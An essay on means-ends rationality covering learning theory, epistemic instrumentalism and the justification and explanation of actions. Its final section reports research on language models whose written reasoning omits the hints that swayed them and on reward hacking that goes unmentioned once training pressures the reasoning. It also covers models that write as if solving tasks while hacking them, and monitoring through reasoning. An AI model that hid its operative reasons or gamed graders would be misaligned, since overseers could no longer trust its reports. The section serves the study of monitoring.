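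The "as possible" matters because a class can be too simple. A class with a single rule has dimension 0 and the best guarantee, since the courier is certain to pick the best rule in it, but that rule may be terrible. If the bridge often closes for repairs on calm days, even the best rule about wind will do badly. The theory favours simple classes, so we have to use our prior knowledge to avoid choosing one that is too simple. Another procedure, structural risk minimisation, partly automates this by comparing several classes and balancing their simplicity against their fit with the data, but someone still has to supply the classes. Sterkenburg accepts that all such guarantees are relative to what the inquirer assumes, and argues that inquiry always starts from assumptions of some kind.

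Kelly rejects arguments like this one because they concern prediction rather than true theories. He also points out that acting on our beliefs can change the conditions under which we collected the data. This is a problem for planners. If the courier learns that the ferry is usually punctual and starts sending all its parcels that way, the extra loading may make the ferry late. Sterkenburg treats these points as limits on where statistical learning theory applies. Within those limits, his argument has an advantage over Schulte's because it gives a rough estimate of how many days of data the courier needs.

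### When can a learner stop making mistakes?

A learner can make many false conjectures but few wrong predictions. If the first 999 emeralds are green and all the rest are blue, someone who follows the natural rule holds a false theory through 999 emeralds but predicts only one colour wrongly. Limiting wrong predictions is therefore a more modest end than limiting false conjectures. In *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, Lu (2026) asks when a learner can be sure of making only finitely many wrong predictions.

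In Lu's setting, a fixed but unknown hypothesis from some class determines the answer to every yes-or-no question the learner might face. The learner gets these questions in any order and finds out the right answer after each prediction. Suppose the courier delivers to an endless series of numbered addresses, only finitely many of which have a locked gate. It can keep a list of the locked gates it has found and predict that every other gate is open. Each mistake adds a gate to the list, so the courier must eventually stop making mistakes, although it can't know in advance how many it will make.

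Lu proves that every successful case has a similar structure. A learner can succeed if and only if we can arrange all the possible finite records of answers in a single order that meets two conditions. Each record contains smaller records, and we treat the one that comes earliest in the order as its key evidence. In the gate example, we put records with more locked gates earlier, and shorter records before longer ones when the number of gates is the same. The key evidence is then the list of locked gates. The conditions are:

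- Two records that contradict each other never have the same key evidence.
- No hypothesis in the class is compatible with an endless series of records in which each comes earlier in the order than the one before.

Under the first condition, the learner can base its predictions on the key evidence alone. Each mistake moves its key evidence earlier in the order, and under the second condition this can happen only finitely many times. For the other half of the proof, Lu takes any successful learner and constructs a suitable order from the examples it gets wrong. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the theorem and its proof, and Lu has published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

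Lu describes the theorem as a means-ends characterisation in Schulte's sense, because it shows exactly when an end is achievable. It isn't a version of Occam's razor, since the order need not put simpler records first and the learner may revise its predictions more often than necessary. It also doesn't give a practical way to find the order. The theorem implies that when the possible questions can be numbered, as the courier's addresses can, a learner can succeed only if the hypotheses can be numbered too. If the courier allows for every possible pattern of locked and open gates, including those with infinitely many of each, there are too many hypotheses to number, so no method can guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop.

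## Are the norms of belief only means to an end?

Schulte and Huber both justify norms of belief by proving that following them serves an end, such as settling on the right answer or having only true beliefs, which makes them epistemic instrumentalists about these norms. Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, find the same approach in W. V. Quine, who compared the study of such norms to engineering. Once an engineer knows what load a bridge has to carry, it is a factual question whether a design will carry it. It is likewise a factual question whether a rule for forming beliefs serves an inquirer's goal of truth.

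In *Means-ends rationality and categorical imperatives in empirical inquiry*, Schulte also recognises principles that people defend as intuitively plausible or as fitting exemplary scientific practice, rather than as means to an end. He thinks it would be doctrinaire to ignore either approach, and he proposes developing both and comparing them. The comparison can count against a plausible principle, as his result with Kevin Kelly about rejecting contradicted hypotheses shows.

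### Are there any categorical imperatives?

Huber goes further in *Belief and Counterfactuals*, arguing that all imperatives are hypothetical. If he is right, every norm of belief or action binds only people who have certain ends.

A norm can mention a desire and still be categorical. *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010) gives the example "if you want to torture children, you should seek psychiatric help." Seeing a psychiatrist isn't a means to torturing children, so the norm doesn't rest on that desire. Huber's thesis allows this norm only if seeing a psychiatrist serves some other end the person has.

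We can reconstruct an argument for the thesis from what Huber says about justification in *Means–End Philosophy*:

1. We should accept a norm only if we can justify it.
2. A norm's seeming right doesn't justify it.
3. We justify a norm by showing that following it is a means to some end.
4. This justifies the norm only for agents who have that end.
5. So we should not accept any norm that supposedly binds agents whatever their ends.

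Huber supports the second step with the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. When he wrote in 2016, mathematicians widely believed the conjecture, but none relied on it in a proof. He thinks philosophers should be equally honest about claims that only seem true.

The third step is the weakest because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kant tried to derive a categorical imperative from the idea of a rational will, without appealing to intuition or to an end someone happens to have. Huber would have to show that every such derivation fails. Even then, a conjecture that nobody has proved, like the one in his own example, may still be true. The argument gives us a reason not to rely on categorical imperatives, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

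### Evidence about things nobody wants to know

In 2003 Thomas Kelly (not the learning theorist Kevin Kelly) published an influential critique of epistemic instrumentalism. He calls people epistemically rational when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and don't believe what it makes improbable. He argues that instrumental reasons depend on a person's goals, whereas reasons for belief don't seem to. If you don't want to ask a question, you have no instrumental reason to raise your hand. But if two people know that the many emeralds examined so far have all been green, both have a strong reason to believe that the next one will be green, however different their goals are.

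An instrumentalist could reply that everyone wants the truth. Kelly answers that some questions don't interest him, such as whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child or whether a certain street in Bakersfield is one-way. He would even prefer not to know how some films end before he sees them. If instrumentalism were right, he could safely read a review that gave away the ending, because his goals would give him no reason to believe it.

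The seminar notes *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) discuss several replies. One is that beliefs aim at truth, so anyone with a belief about Humphrey's family also has the aim of getting it right. Kelly thinks this is a bad inference. The aim of a heart is to pump blood, but having a heart doesn't give you the *goal* of having one that pumps blood.

Adam Leite replied in 2007 that evidence alone doesn't give anyone a reason to form a belief. People have strong evidence for countless pointless claims, and it isn't irrational to ignore those claims. This seems right, but Kelly needs only a weaker claim. Someone who sees a photograph of Bertrand Russell writing with his left hand doesn't have to form any view about which hand he favored. But if she does form one, and has no other evidence, it would be irrational for her to conclude that Russell was right-handed, even though she doesn't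 care which hand he used.

### Reasons relative to a goal

Brössel and colleagues agree with Kelly that epistemic rationality consists in following the evidence, but they deny that this makes it independent of goals. They distinguish between a reason that merely exists and a "de facto" reason, which is a reason for a particular person. A financial reason to buy a lottery ticket exists if buying it would maximise expected gain, even if nobody wants the money, but it is a de facto reason only for people who do. Similarly, evidence always provides a reason to believe something *given the goal of believing the truth about it*, but you have a de facto reason only if you have that goal.

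In one example, a man has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, believes it and becomes depressed. Therapy could rid him of the belief while leaving him with the evidence. If losing the belief would best serve his actual goals, it would be epistemically irrational but de facto rational for him to lose it.

This answers an objection in *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010). According to the objection, if epistemic rationality depended on our goals, nothing would be epistemically rational or irrational for someone with no epistemic goals. On the new account, we can still judge that person's beliefs by how well they serve the goal of truth. Kelly anticipated this reply and objected that only the goals someone actually has affect what is instrumentally rational for them. Brössel and colleagues respond with the example of a man who deliberately gives money away in a way that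 can never profit him. He is financially irrational though de facto rational, but nobody concludes from this that financial rationality has nothing to do with means and ends.

The account makes reasons very easy to come by. Relative to the goal of murder, there is a reason for everyone to buy poison. Brössel and colleagues claim that truth is the default goal of belief, as it is of assertion, but not that everybody always has this goal. They use this to explain why it sounds paradoxical to say "I have overwhelming evidence that this is true, but no reason to think it is." Listeners assume that the speaker wants the truth. But such statements still sound wrong when the speaker rejects that goal, as in "I don't want to know how the film ends, so this reliable review gives me no reason to think the hero dies."

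The account also needs a careful definition of a means to the truth. If the bridge is shut, the surest way to believe the truth is to believe that it is shut, even for someone who has read on a normally reliable notice that it is open. To avoid making every true belief rational, an instrumentalist has to ask which belief is *likely* to be true given the person's evidence. Brössel and colleagues suggest that both they and Kelly could accept this view.

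### Which ends count?

Lockard (2013), in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, distinguishes two versions of the view. Intellectualists hold that rational beliefs come from following rules that serve epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Pragmatists hold that the rules can serve any ends a person has. Suppose the woman with the van would drive more calmly onto the ferry if she believed that ferries never sink. A rule that gave her this belief might be rational for a pragmatist but not for an intellectualist. Schulte is on the intellectualist side, since all the ends he considers concern inquiry. Brössel and colleagues allow both kinds of assessment but call only the intellectualist kind "epistemic". Lockard rejects both versions and traces them to a mistake about what it means to call standards of rationality normative.

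In *Justifying method choice*, Grüne-Yanoff (2020) argues that goals affect even what scientists count as evidence. Some scientists accept a hypothesis at the 95% confidence level, while others, who want more strongly to avoid error, require 99%. Kelly can reply that the data are equally strong for both groups, who differ only about how strong data must be before they act on them or publish. But scientists also have to choose between statistical methods that can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Grüne-Yanoff describes these methods as rules of thumb that work for some purposes and fail for others, and concludes that no single rule leads from evidence to belief for everyone.

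He accepts that people treat evidence as a reason even when they have no relevant goal, but thinks they are mistaken. A scientist who uses a model only for prediction may be tempted to draw conclusions about causes. That habit may be useful elsewhere, so we can explain the temptation without supposing that she has a reason to give in to it. This account is plausible for some scientific habits but less convincing for the photograph of Russell, which seems to support a conclusion about his handedness, not merely tempt people to draw one.

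### Trading one falsehood for many truths

If true beliefs are the end, it might be worth accepting one falsehood to gain many truths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives an example from Richard Fumerton. Someone with no evidence that God exists believes it anyway, because this improves his chance of a large grant from an unscrupulous religious agency. The grant would let him learn many interesting truths. But the belief would still seem epistemically irrational, however many truths he learned.

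Some theories explain what we ought to believe by the value of states such as having true beliefs. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that they face a similar problem to moral theories that explain what we ought to do by the value of the results. A well-known objection to those moral theories is that they seem to require a doctor to kill a healthy patient if the patient's organs would save five others.

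An instrumentalist can restrict which results count. On a theory that Isaac Levi published in 1967, a scientist should choose the hypothesis with the best combination of probable truth and informativeness, and ignore any later benefits of accepting it, such as a place on a project open only to believers. The goal that Brössel and colleagues use also excludes such benefits, because believing in God for the sake of a grant isn't a means to the truth *about whether God exists*, whatever else the believer goes on to learn. The problem doesn't arise for Schulte's theorems, because in his model the same observations arrive whatever the inquirer conjectures, so believing something false can't bring extra data.

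It is hard to explain the restriction in terms of means and ends. Someone who wanted money wouldn't refuse to spend one dollar to make a hundred, so it is unclear why someone who wants truth should refuse a similar trade. Some instrumentalists instead accept the trade and try to explain why it only seems wrong. Brössel and colleagues can say that the believer is irrational relative to the goal of believing the truth about God, but rational relative to his wider goals. This describes the case well, but it means that someone who pursues truth as effectively as possible can be epistemically irrational.

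### Steps towards an end you will miss

A ticket is a necessary means to sailing on the ferry, but a courier that will arrive after the ferry leaves has no reason to buy one. Similarly, consistency is necessary for having only true beliefs, but no ordinary person has only true beliefs. Why should someone who will not achieve this end be consistent?

Huber replies that we can't expect more of a norm that we are able to follow. Even an ideal reasoner can't foresee the future, so no rule it could follow would guarantee that it believed all truths and nothing else. He adds that consistency alone won't persuade people to accept a theory, but an inconsistent theory would be even harder to accept. A limited end can also make later success more valuable. For example, suppose an agent follows the royal rule and has a true belief about how remote a possibility is. On Huber's account, it then avoids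 disbelieving that possibility if it is actual, without further effort.

This defends the royal rule better than it defends consistency. Someone who wants many true beliefs and few false ones, like the author who expects errors in her book, still needs a different reason to be consistent.

James Joyce's 1998 argument avoids this problem by using degrees of belief and an end that people can achieve to a greater or lesser extent. Suppose the courier is 80% confident that the bridge is open and 30% confident that it is closed. These figures break the laws of probability because they add up to more than 100%. The Brier score is one way to measure their inaccuracy. For each claim, we square the difference between the courier's confidence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then add up the squares. A lower score means greater accuracy.

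| Confidence that the bridge is open / closed | Score if it is open | Score if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 30% | 0.130 | 1.130 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The second pair is more accurate whether the bridge is open or closed. Joyce proved, under certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, that whenever degrees of belief break the laws of probability, there are others that obey the laws and are at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in at least one. So the courier can become more accurate by changing its degrees of belief, even if it will never be perfectly accurate. But not every change that satisfies the laws is an improvement. If the courier switched to 10% and 90% and the bridge was open, its score would rise to 1.62.

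To justify following the evidence, Brössel and colleagues use Joyce's theorem when beliefs come in degrees and the consistency argument when they don't. They define what the evidence supports by the degrees of belief that the agent would have, given that evidence, if it obeyed the relevant laws. But those laws don't determine the degrees of belief an agent starts with, so two people could obey them, see the same green emeralds, and make opposite predictions about the next one. The theorems therefore don't establish Kelly's original claim that both people have a reason to expect a green emerald. To establish it, an instrumentalist needs further norms, such as Schulte's for choosing a conjecture.

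### Why take the means?

Harvey Siegel argues that hypothetical norms can't exist without categorical ones. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* reconstructs his argument with Mark, a smoker who wants better health. The rule "to improve your health, stop smoking" binds Mark only if he has good grounds for believing that stopping will help. If the norms for having good grounds are hypothetical too, they bind him only if he also has good grounds for believing that following those norms serves his epistemic ends. The same condition applies to these further grounds, and so on forever. Siegel concludes that at least one norm about evidence must be categorical.

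*Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* replies that a norm can apply to someone without binding them. Suppose the best way to win money at blackjack is to double your bet when you hold eleven and the dealer shows a six. If Jeff does this while trying to lose, he has made a good bet, though he had no obligation to make it. In the same way, Mark's belief about smoking can meet the norms of evidence whether or not they bind him, so he doesn't need an endless series of further grounds.

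The reply doesn't explain why Mark should take the means to his end, even if he has excellent evidence about what those means are. We can't answer by saying that taking the means serves his ends, since he is asking why he should do what serves them. Bratman's appeal to self-governance won't help Huber either if it relies on a reason to govern ourselves that doesn't depend on our ends.

On the wide-scope reading, the instrumental norm seems to apply to everyone, whatever their ends are. If so, it is itself a categorical imperative and Huber's thesis is false. Critics could then no longer dismiss other categorical imperatives just for being categorical, which would encourage those who defend them.

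Huber could avoid this by treating "you ought to take the means, given your end" as another way of saying that those are the means to that end. It would then be a factual claim, so it would need evidence but not the authority that a command needs. This reading fits Quine's comparison with engineering. But Mark could then accept that he "ought" to stop smoking, in this sense, and still wonder whether to stop.

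Brössel and colleagues seem to want more than this, because they hold that having a goal turns a hypothetical reason into a de facto one. Bratman's bootstrapping objection then appears to apply. If White's pointless decision to rotate his bathroom tiles doesn't give him a reason to lift them, it is hard to see how the mere goal of knowing how many dust motes are on a desk could give anyone a reason to count them. Wallace likewise denies that we have to take the means to everything we merely desire. Brössel and colleagues could set pointless goals aside, because they leave open that some goals are objectively valid. But if a goal is valid even for people who don't want it, those people seem to be subject to a norm that doesn't depend on their ends, and Huber's later thesis rules out such norms.

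### What the critics want from a norm

Huber thinks his norms don't bind an agent who lacks the relevant cognitive end, and he sees nothing wrong with such an agent. He quotes Frederick the Great's remark that everyone should find salvation in their own way.

Stephen Grimm thinks this leaves out part of what we mean when we call a belief unjustified. In his example, someone idly glances over a desk and concludes that there are eighteen motes of dust on it. According to Grimm, if we call this belief unjustified, we are criticising the person, perhaps even reproaching her, and not merely rating her skill at finding the truth. If she accepts the criticism, she seems to have a reason to reconsider.

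But we can call a belief unjustified without blaming the person who holds it. William Alston imagines someone who believes a prediction about next year's harvest because his culture reads harvests from tea leaves and forbids anyone to question the practice. An instrumentalist can also explain many cases in which we do blame people. If the courier tells the nurse, without checking, that the ferry is on time, she may leave her ward for nothing. Grimm himself explains our criticism of trivial beliefs by their possible use to other people. He thinks we have a general obligation to preserve what others might need, but *Against Epistemic Teleology* objects that this obligation would forbid us to crumple up a scrap of paper that someone might want.

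Kelly's *Online Papers* suggests where the two sides can agree. Kelly describes good theoretical reasoning as sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons, and he allows that our reasons for seeking evidence can be instrumental. The courier's deliveries give it a reason to look up the ferry's record, but they don't affect what the record supports. Huber can accept this too, since he thinks evidence serves the goal of truth whether or not anyone has that goal. The two views still differ about someone who accidentally hears how a film ends and somehow doesn't believe it. On Kelly's view, she is ignoring a reason she has, while on Huber's, she has failed by the standard of truth but has done nothing wrong if all she wanted was to be surprised.

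## When is a planning agent's action justified?

A nurse who meets the courier at the quay may ask, "Why did you take the ferry?" She may want to know what led the courier to take it, whether taking it made sense given what the courier intended and believed, or whether it was the right thing to do. "Because the bridge was closed" could answer all three questions, so they are easy to confuse.

Sometimes a single fact both justifies and explains an action. In an example from Alvarez (2008), the fact that someone needs iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach, and if she eats it because she needs iron, that fact is also her reason for eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls a reason "normative" if it favours the action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge, and "motivating" if the agent takes it to favour the action and it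 guides her in acting.

An action can be explicable, and even coherent, without being justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Galahad, who is sticking pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans, wants to destroy them and thinks the pins will help. His hatred and his beliefs explain what he is doing, but nothing justifies it. His attitudes still fit together, since he is taking what he believes to be an effective means to his end.

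### Asking "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person replies, "I didn't know I was doing that," but it does if he replies, "For no particular reason," as someone idly doodling might.

Suppose we ask the courier why it is turning left. It is turning left to reach the quay, going to the quay to board the ferry, boarding to get across, and crossing to deliver the medicine. Each answer gives an end to which the previous action is a means. If we ask "How?" instead, we go back down the same series, from the delivery to the left turn. Anscombe thought this was the order Aristotle described in his account of practical reasoning, and that an action has this order even if the agent never thought through the steps. The series stops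 at something the agent does for its own sake.

In its answers, the agent can also cite actions it hasn't started. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between answering "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it". The courier can therefore explain its left turn by a crossing that is still an hour away, and its answers describe the same hierarchy of plans as Bratman's theory.

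Side effects don't appear in the series. In a case based on Anscombe's, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, and he keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He pumps to fill the cistern, and he fills it to get paid. He does nothing *in order to* poison the people in the house, so a complete list of his ends leaves out the poisoning, which is the worst thing he is doing. The courier's answers similarly leave out the tourist who loses her place on the ferry.

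The answers don't reveal mistakes either. A courier driving to a closed bridge because it read yesterday's notice will answer exactly as it would if the bridge were open.

### Four tests

To judge the courier's action rather than just explain it, we can ask four further questions:

- Do its intentions fit with one another and with its beliefs?
- Are its beliefs about what each route would lead to well formed? They should be consistent, respond to what the courier has learned, and hold fixed whatever its choice can't influence.
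- Is its method of forming such beliefs a good means to the truth?
- Is its end worth pursuing?

Bratman's theory provides the test of coherence, Huber's the test of belief, and Schulte's the test of method. None of the three theories provides the test of ends. Using the four tests together is an interpretation that none of the three authors has proposed. Someone could accept one of the theories and reject the others.

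The tests of belief and method can give different results. A courier that always expects the ferry to break down some day may have consistent beliefs and revise them flawlessly, but its method isn't reliable. Conversely, a courier might ignore all reports about the ferry this year and adopt a reliable rule next year. Its method as a whole would still converge to the truth, so it would count as reliable, although its belief this morning would be badly formed. (Schulte's demand for speed would exclude such a delay.)

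The following five couriers do differently on the tests:

| What the courier does | Coherent intentions | Well-formed beliefs | Good method | Worthwhile end | Reaches its end by noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears that the bridge is closed and takes the ferry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to be in two places at once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes the ferry on the day of its first breakdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
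| Tosses a coin to decide whether the ferry is running | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes an empty box to the island | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The courier that hears about the bridge checks that the ferry is running, crosses, and hands over the medicine at ten to twelve. If there is no other reason against crossing, its action is both rational and right.

Suppose a courier intends to bring medicine to a nurse at the clinic by noon. It also intends to wait at the depot until half past eleven for a second parcel, although it knows that it can't do both. It waits, and the nurse leaves her ward for nothing. On Bratman's theory, the courier is at fault for holding intentions that it believes it can't carry out together, whatever the parcels contain. But if the second parcel contains blood for an urgent operation and matters more than the medicine, the courier was right to wait, even though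 its intentions were incoherent. It should also have told the nurse not to come.

When the ferry broke down for the first time, the courier had every reason to expect the crossing to succeed, because it had followed the ferry's record for years. A cargo plane would have got the medicine there by noon. So in one sense the courier ought to have used the plane, but in another sense it ought to have used the ferry, as it did, given what it knew.

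Someone who is still deciding needs the second of these senses of "ought". Suppose the courier can put the medicine in a cool box, which will weaken it slightly, or in one of two freezers. One freezer will preserve it perfectly and the other will ruin it, and the courier can't tell which is which. It should use the cool box, even though it knows that one of the freezers would be better. Frank Jackson published a case with this structure in 1991, about a doctor choosing between drugs. The courier's case also shows that the belief and method tests are incomplete. Even if nothing is wrong with the courier's beliefs about the freezers, it has to weigh a small certain loss against a large possible one to choose the cool box, and neither test covers that.

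The coin toss gave the courier no information about the ferry, so its grade of disbelief in a cancellation shouldn't have changed. If it tosses the coin every morning, its opinion will keep switching. The medicine still arrived, so taking the ferry was right on the facts, but the clinic would be unwise to use this courier again.

A courier can also be lucky while passing every test. Suppose it relies on the ferry company's website, which has been accurate for years. This morning the page is frozen on yesterday's status, but the ferry happens to be running. The courier would have believed the same thing if the ferry had been cancelled, so by Nozick's condition it doesn't know that the ferry is running. Its action is still justified under all three theories. That seems right, because the courier had no sign that anything was wrong.

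*The empty box.* This courier knows the box is empty and takes it to the island for no further purpose, though its planning is excellent. On Bratman's theory, it would be incoherent if it kept this end but didn't buy a ticket. According to the bootstrapping objection, though, deciding to make the trip doesn't give it a reason to buy one. We can use Huber's and Schulte's theories to judge whether its beliefs about the ferry serve the truth, but not whether it should take an empty box to the island.

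We can often assess an end by means-end reasoning too. Delivering the medicine, for example, is worthwhile because it helps the clinic treat its patients. But then we have to assess that further end, and eventually we reach an end that serves no other. To judge that one, we need a theory of what is valuable. Raz's facilitative principle has the same limit, since it derives reasons for means from reasons for ends but doesn't identify which ends we have reason to pursue.

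Even a worthwhile end isn't enough to justify an action. Passing a class is a good end, but the student still shouldn't cheat. The man at the pump may need his pay to feed his family, and he could pass all four tests while poisoning a household. To show that an action was right, we would also have to defend its means and side effects, and we can't derive from any of the three theories which ones are acceptable.

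### Robots that explain themselves

A machine courier could answer the nurse's question itself, but it would have to decide when to offer an explanation and what to include. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied both problems with a survey about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to move used cups from the table to the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

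The 33 participants were students, researchers and other academics, and 70% were aged 25 to 34. Each read several of six such scenarios. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). On the fitted curve, someone who wasn't surprised at all had about a 42% chance of wanting one, compared with about 89% for someone in the middle of the scale. The average usefulness ratings were:

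| What the explanation contained | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The overall goal probably did so badly as an explanation because the user had set it. Someone who has just asked the robot to put the cups in the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that it is clearing the cups. The user lacks the belief that connects the surprising action to the goal. In this case, that belief is that the dishwasher is closed and the robot can't open it with its hands full. Anscombe's series of ends is therefore only part of a useful answer.

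Wang and colleagues turned these results into two procedures for BDI robots. The first determines when the robot explains an action. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions the user expects to come next. If its next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. The second constructs the explanation. It collects the conditions that made the robot adopt the larger plans behind its current one, and finds the next step that will change one of those conditions. The robot then reports the conditions and the steps up to that point. A courier using these procedures might tell the nurse, "The bridge is closed, so I am driving to the quay to take the ferry."

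The survey is a modest basis for a design. The regression used 120 responses from 33 people, so many came from the same people, and the participants read about a robot instead of working with one. Wang and colleagues ran the procedures in a simulated household but haven't yet tested them with users. The rule for when to explain also ignores circumstances. If the courier has once explained turning back from the bridge because of wind, it won't give an explanation when it turns back next week because the clinic has moved its patients, although the nurse may be just as surprised.

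### What an explanation is for

No single explanation suits everyone. The nurse needs one sentence about the bridge, an engineer repairing the courier needs to know how it came to believe that the bridge was closed, and someone investigating an accident may need its whole record of beliefs and plans.

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) builds a general theory on this point. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain machine learning systems whose workings are too complex for people to follow. Researchers in the field disagree about what a good explanation is, and Buchholz, drawing on Schulte and Huber, argues that this is partly because they have different ends. On his account, a method of explanation is an instrument for explaining a *topic* to a *stakeholder* to achieve a *goal*, and we can't say whether it is suitable until we have specified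 all three.

Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application. From a counterfactual explanation, the applicant learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent her the money if she had earned £45,000. This explains how the system's output depends on its input, and one goal is to show her how she could get a loan in future. Another method, LIME, approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a particular prediction. Buchholz classes it as a method for people who operate the system or make decisions with it, and its goal is to help them trust the system.

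The counterfactual about the loan is easier to test than one about the courier's untaken crossing, because the bank can rerun the same system with a different income. But this tests only what the system would do. If the applicant took a second job to earn £45,000, other facts about her might change too, and she might still not get the loan.

The account can also distinguish between explanation methods that produce similar sentences. One method, used with an image classifier, produces explanations such as that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. These explanations describe visible features that distinguish the bird from other species. Another method, used with a self-driving car, produces the explanation that the car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. This method starts from a record of which parts of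 the scene the system attended to, so its explanation is about the system's internal state.

The norm behind Buchholz's account is that an agent with an epistemic end ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. This is too demanding if it applies to each method separately. If two methods would each give the applicant all she needs, the bank doesn't have to use both, just as the courier doesn't have to take both routes on a calm day. Buchholz recognises that several instruments usually suit an end, so it would be better to say that the bank ought to use one of the two methods.

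The goals raise a more serious problem. If the goal is trust, a flattering falsehood might achieve it better than the truth. Buchholz deliberately uses "explanation" for whatever these techniques produce, whether or not it meets a stricter definition, so a falsehood can still count as one. He can rule it out by also requiring the explanation to give the stakeholder true beliefs about the topic. But then someone has to decide that operators should trust a system only when it deserves trust, which is a judgement about ends. Laws can leave this open too. Buchholz pointed out in 2022 that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its draft AI Act specified exactly what its transparency requirements were meant to help people know.

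### Stated and operative reasons

An explanation of an action can be false even if every fact in it is true. Suppose the courier tells the nurse that it took the ferry because the bridge was closed. The bridge was closed, but the courier would have taken the ferry anyway, because the courier's operator earns a commission on ferry tickets. The closure is the *stated* reason for taking the ferry, and the commission is the *operative* reason.

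An engineer can usually check this in a BDI agent. The control loop uses stored beliefs and intentions to select each action, and the robot in the kitchen builds its explanation from the same records. If a belief about the commission triggered the plan, the plan will list that belief as a condition.

Language models that reason in writing before they answer seem to offer something similar. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as showing their working, and tests whether that working is faithful to how they reach their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers could check whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1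 39%.

These results don't hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The share of influential hints they acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also depended on the type of hint. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to what the user thought and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

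Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and usually leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a nurse who sees only the answer learns less about what influenced it than an engineer who can read the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

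Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it exploited a flaw in a task's grading instead of doing the task. During training, mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

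If hacks rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the silence. The run wasn't part of any production model. But training that discourages a model from writing about hacking rewards it for writing something else, whether or not it hacks.

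A model can also learn to give a false rationale without any penalty aimed at its reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models learned to hack their tasks. When the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, they kept hacking but wrote as though they were solving the problem.

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by three small models, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the model relies on the written steps, the error should carry through to the answer. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The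 model seems to rely on its written steps mainly when a task is hard for it. A language-model courier might therefore depend on its written reasoning when planning a day with twenty stops, but not when choosing between two familiar roads.

This experiment and the hint tests measure different things. A courier's notes may determine its route but leave out the commission that influenced what it wrote. So Jia and Mu claim only that the text can constrain the answer, not that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

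A model's reasoning can help someone watching for bad behaviour even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker model was better at monitoring a stronger one when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and better still when it could read the reasoning behind answers to follow-up questions. This advantage may not last, because *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

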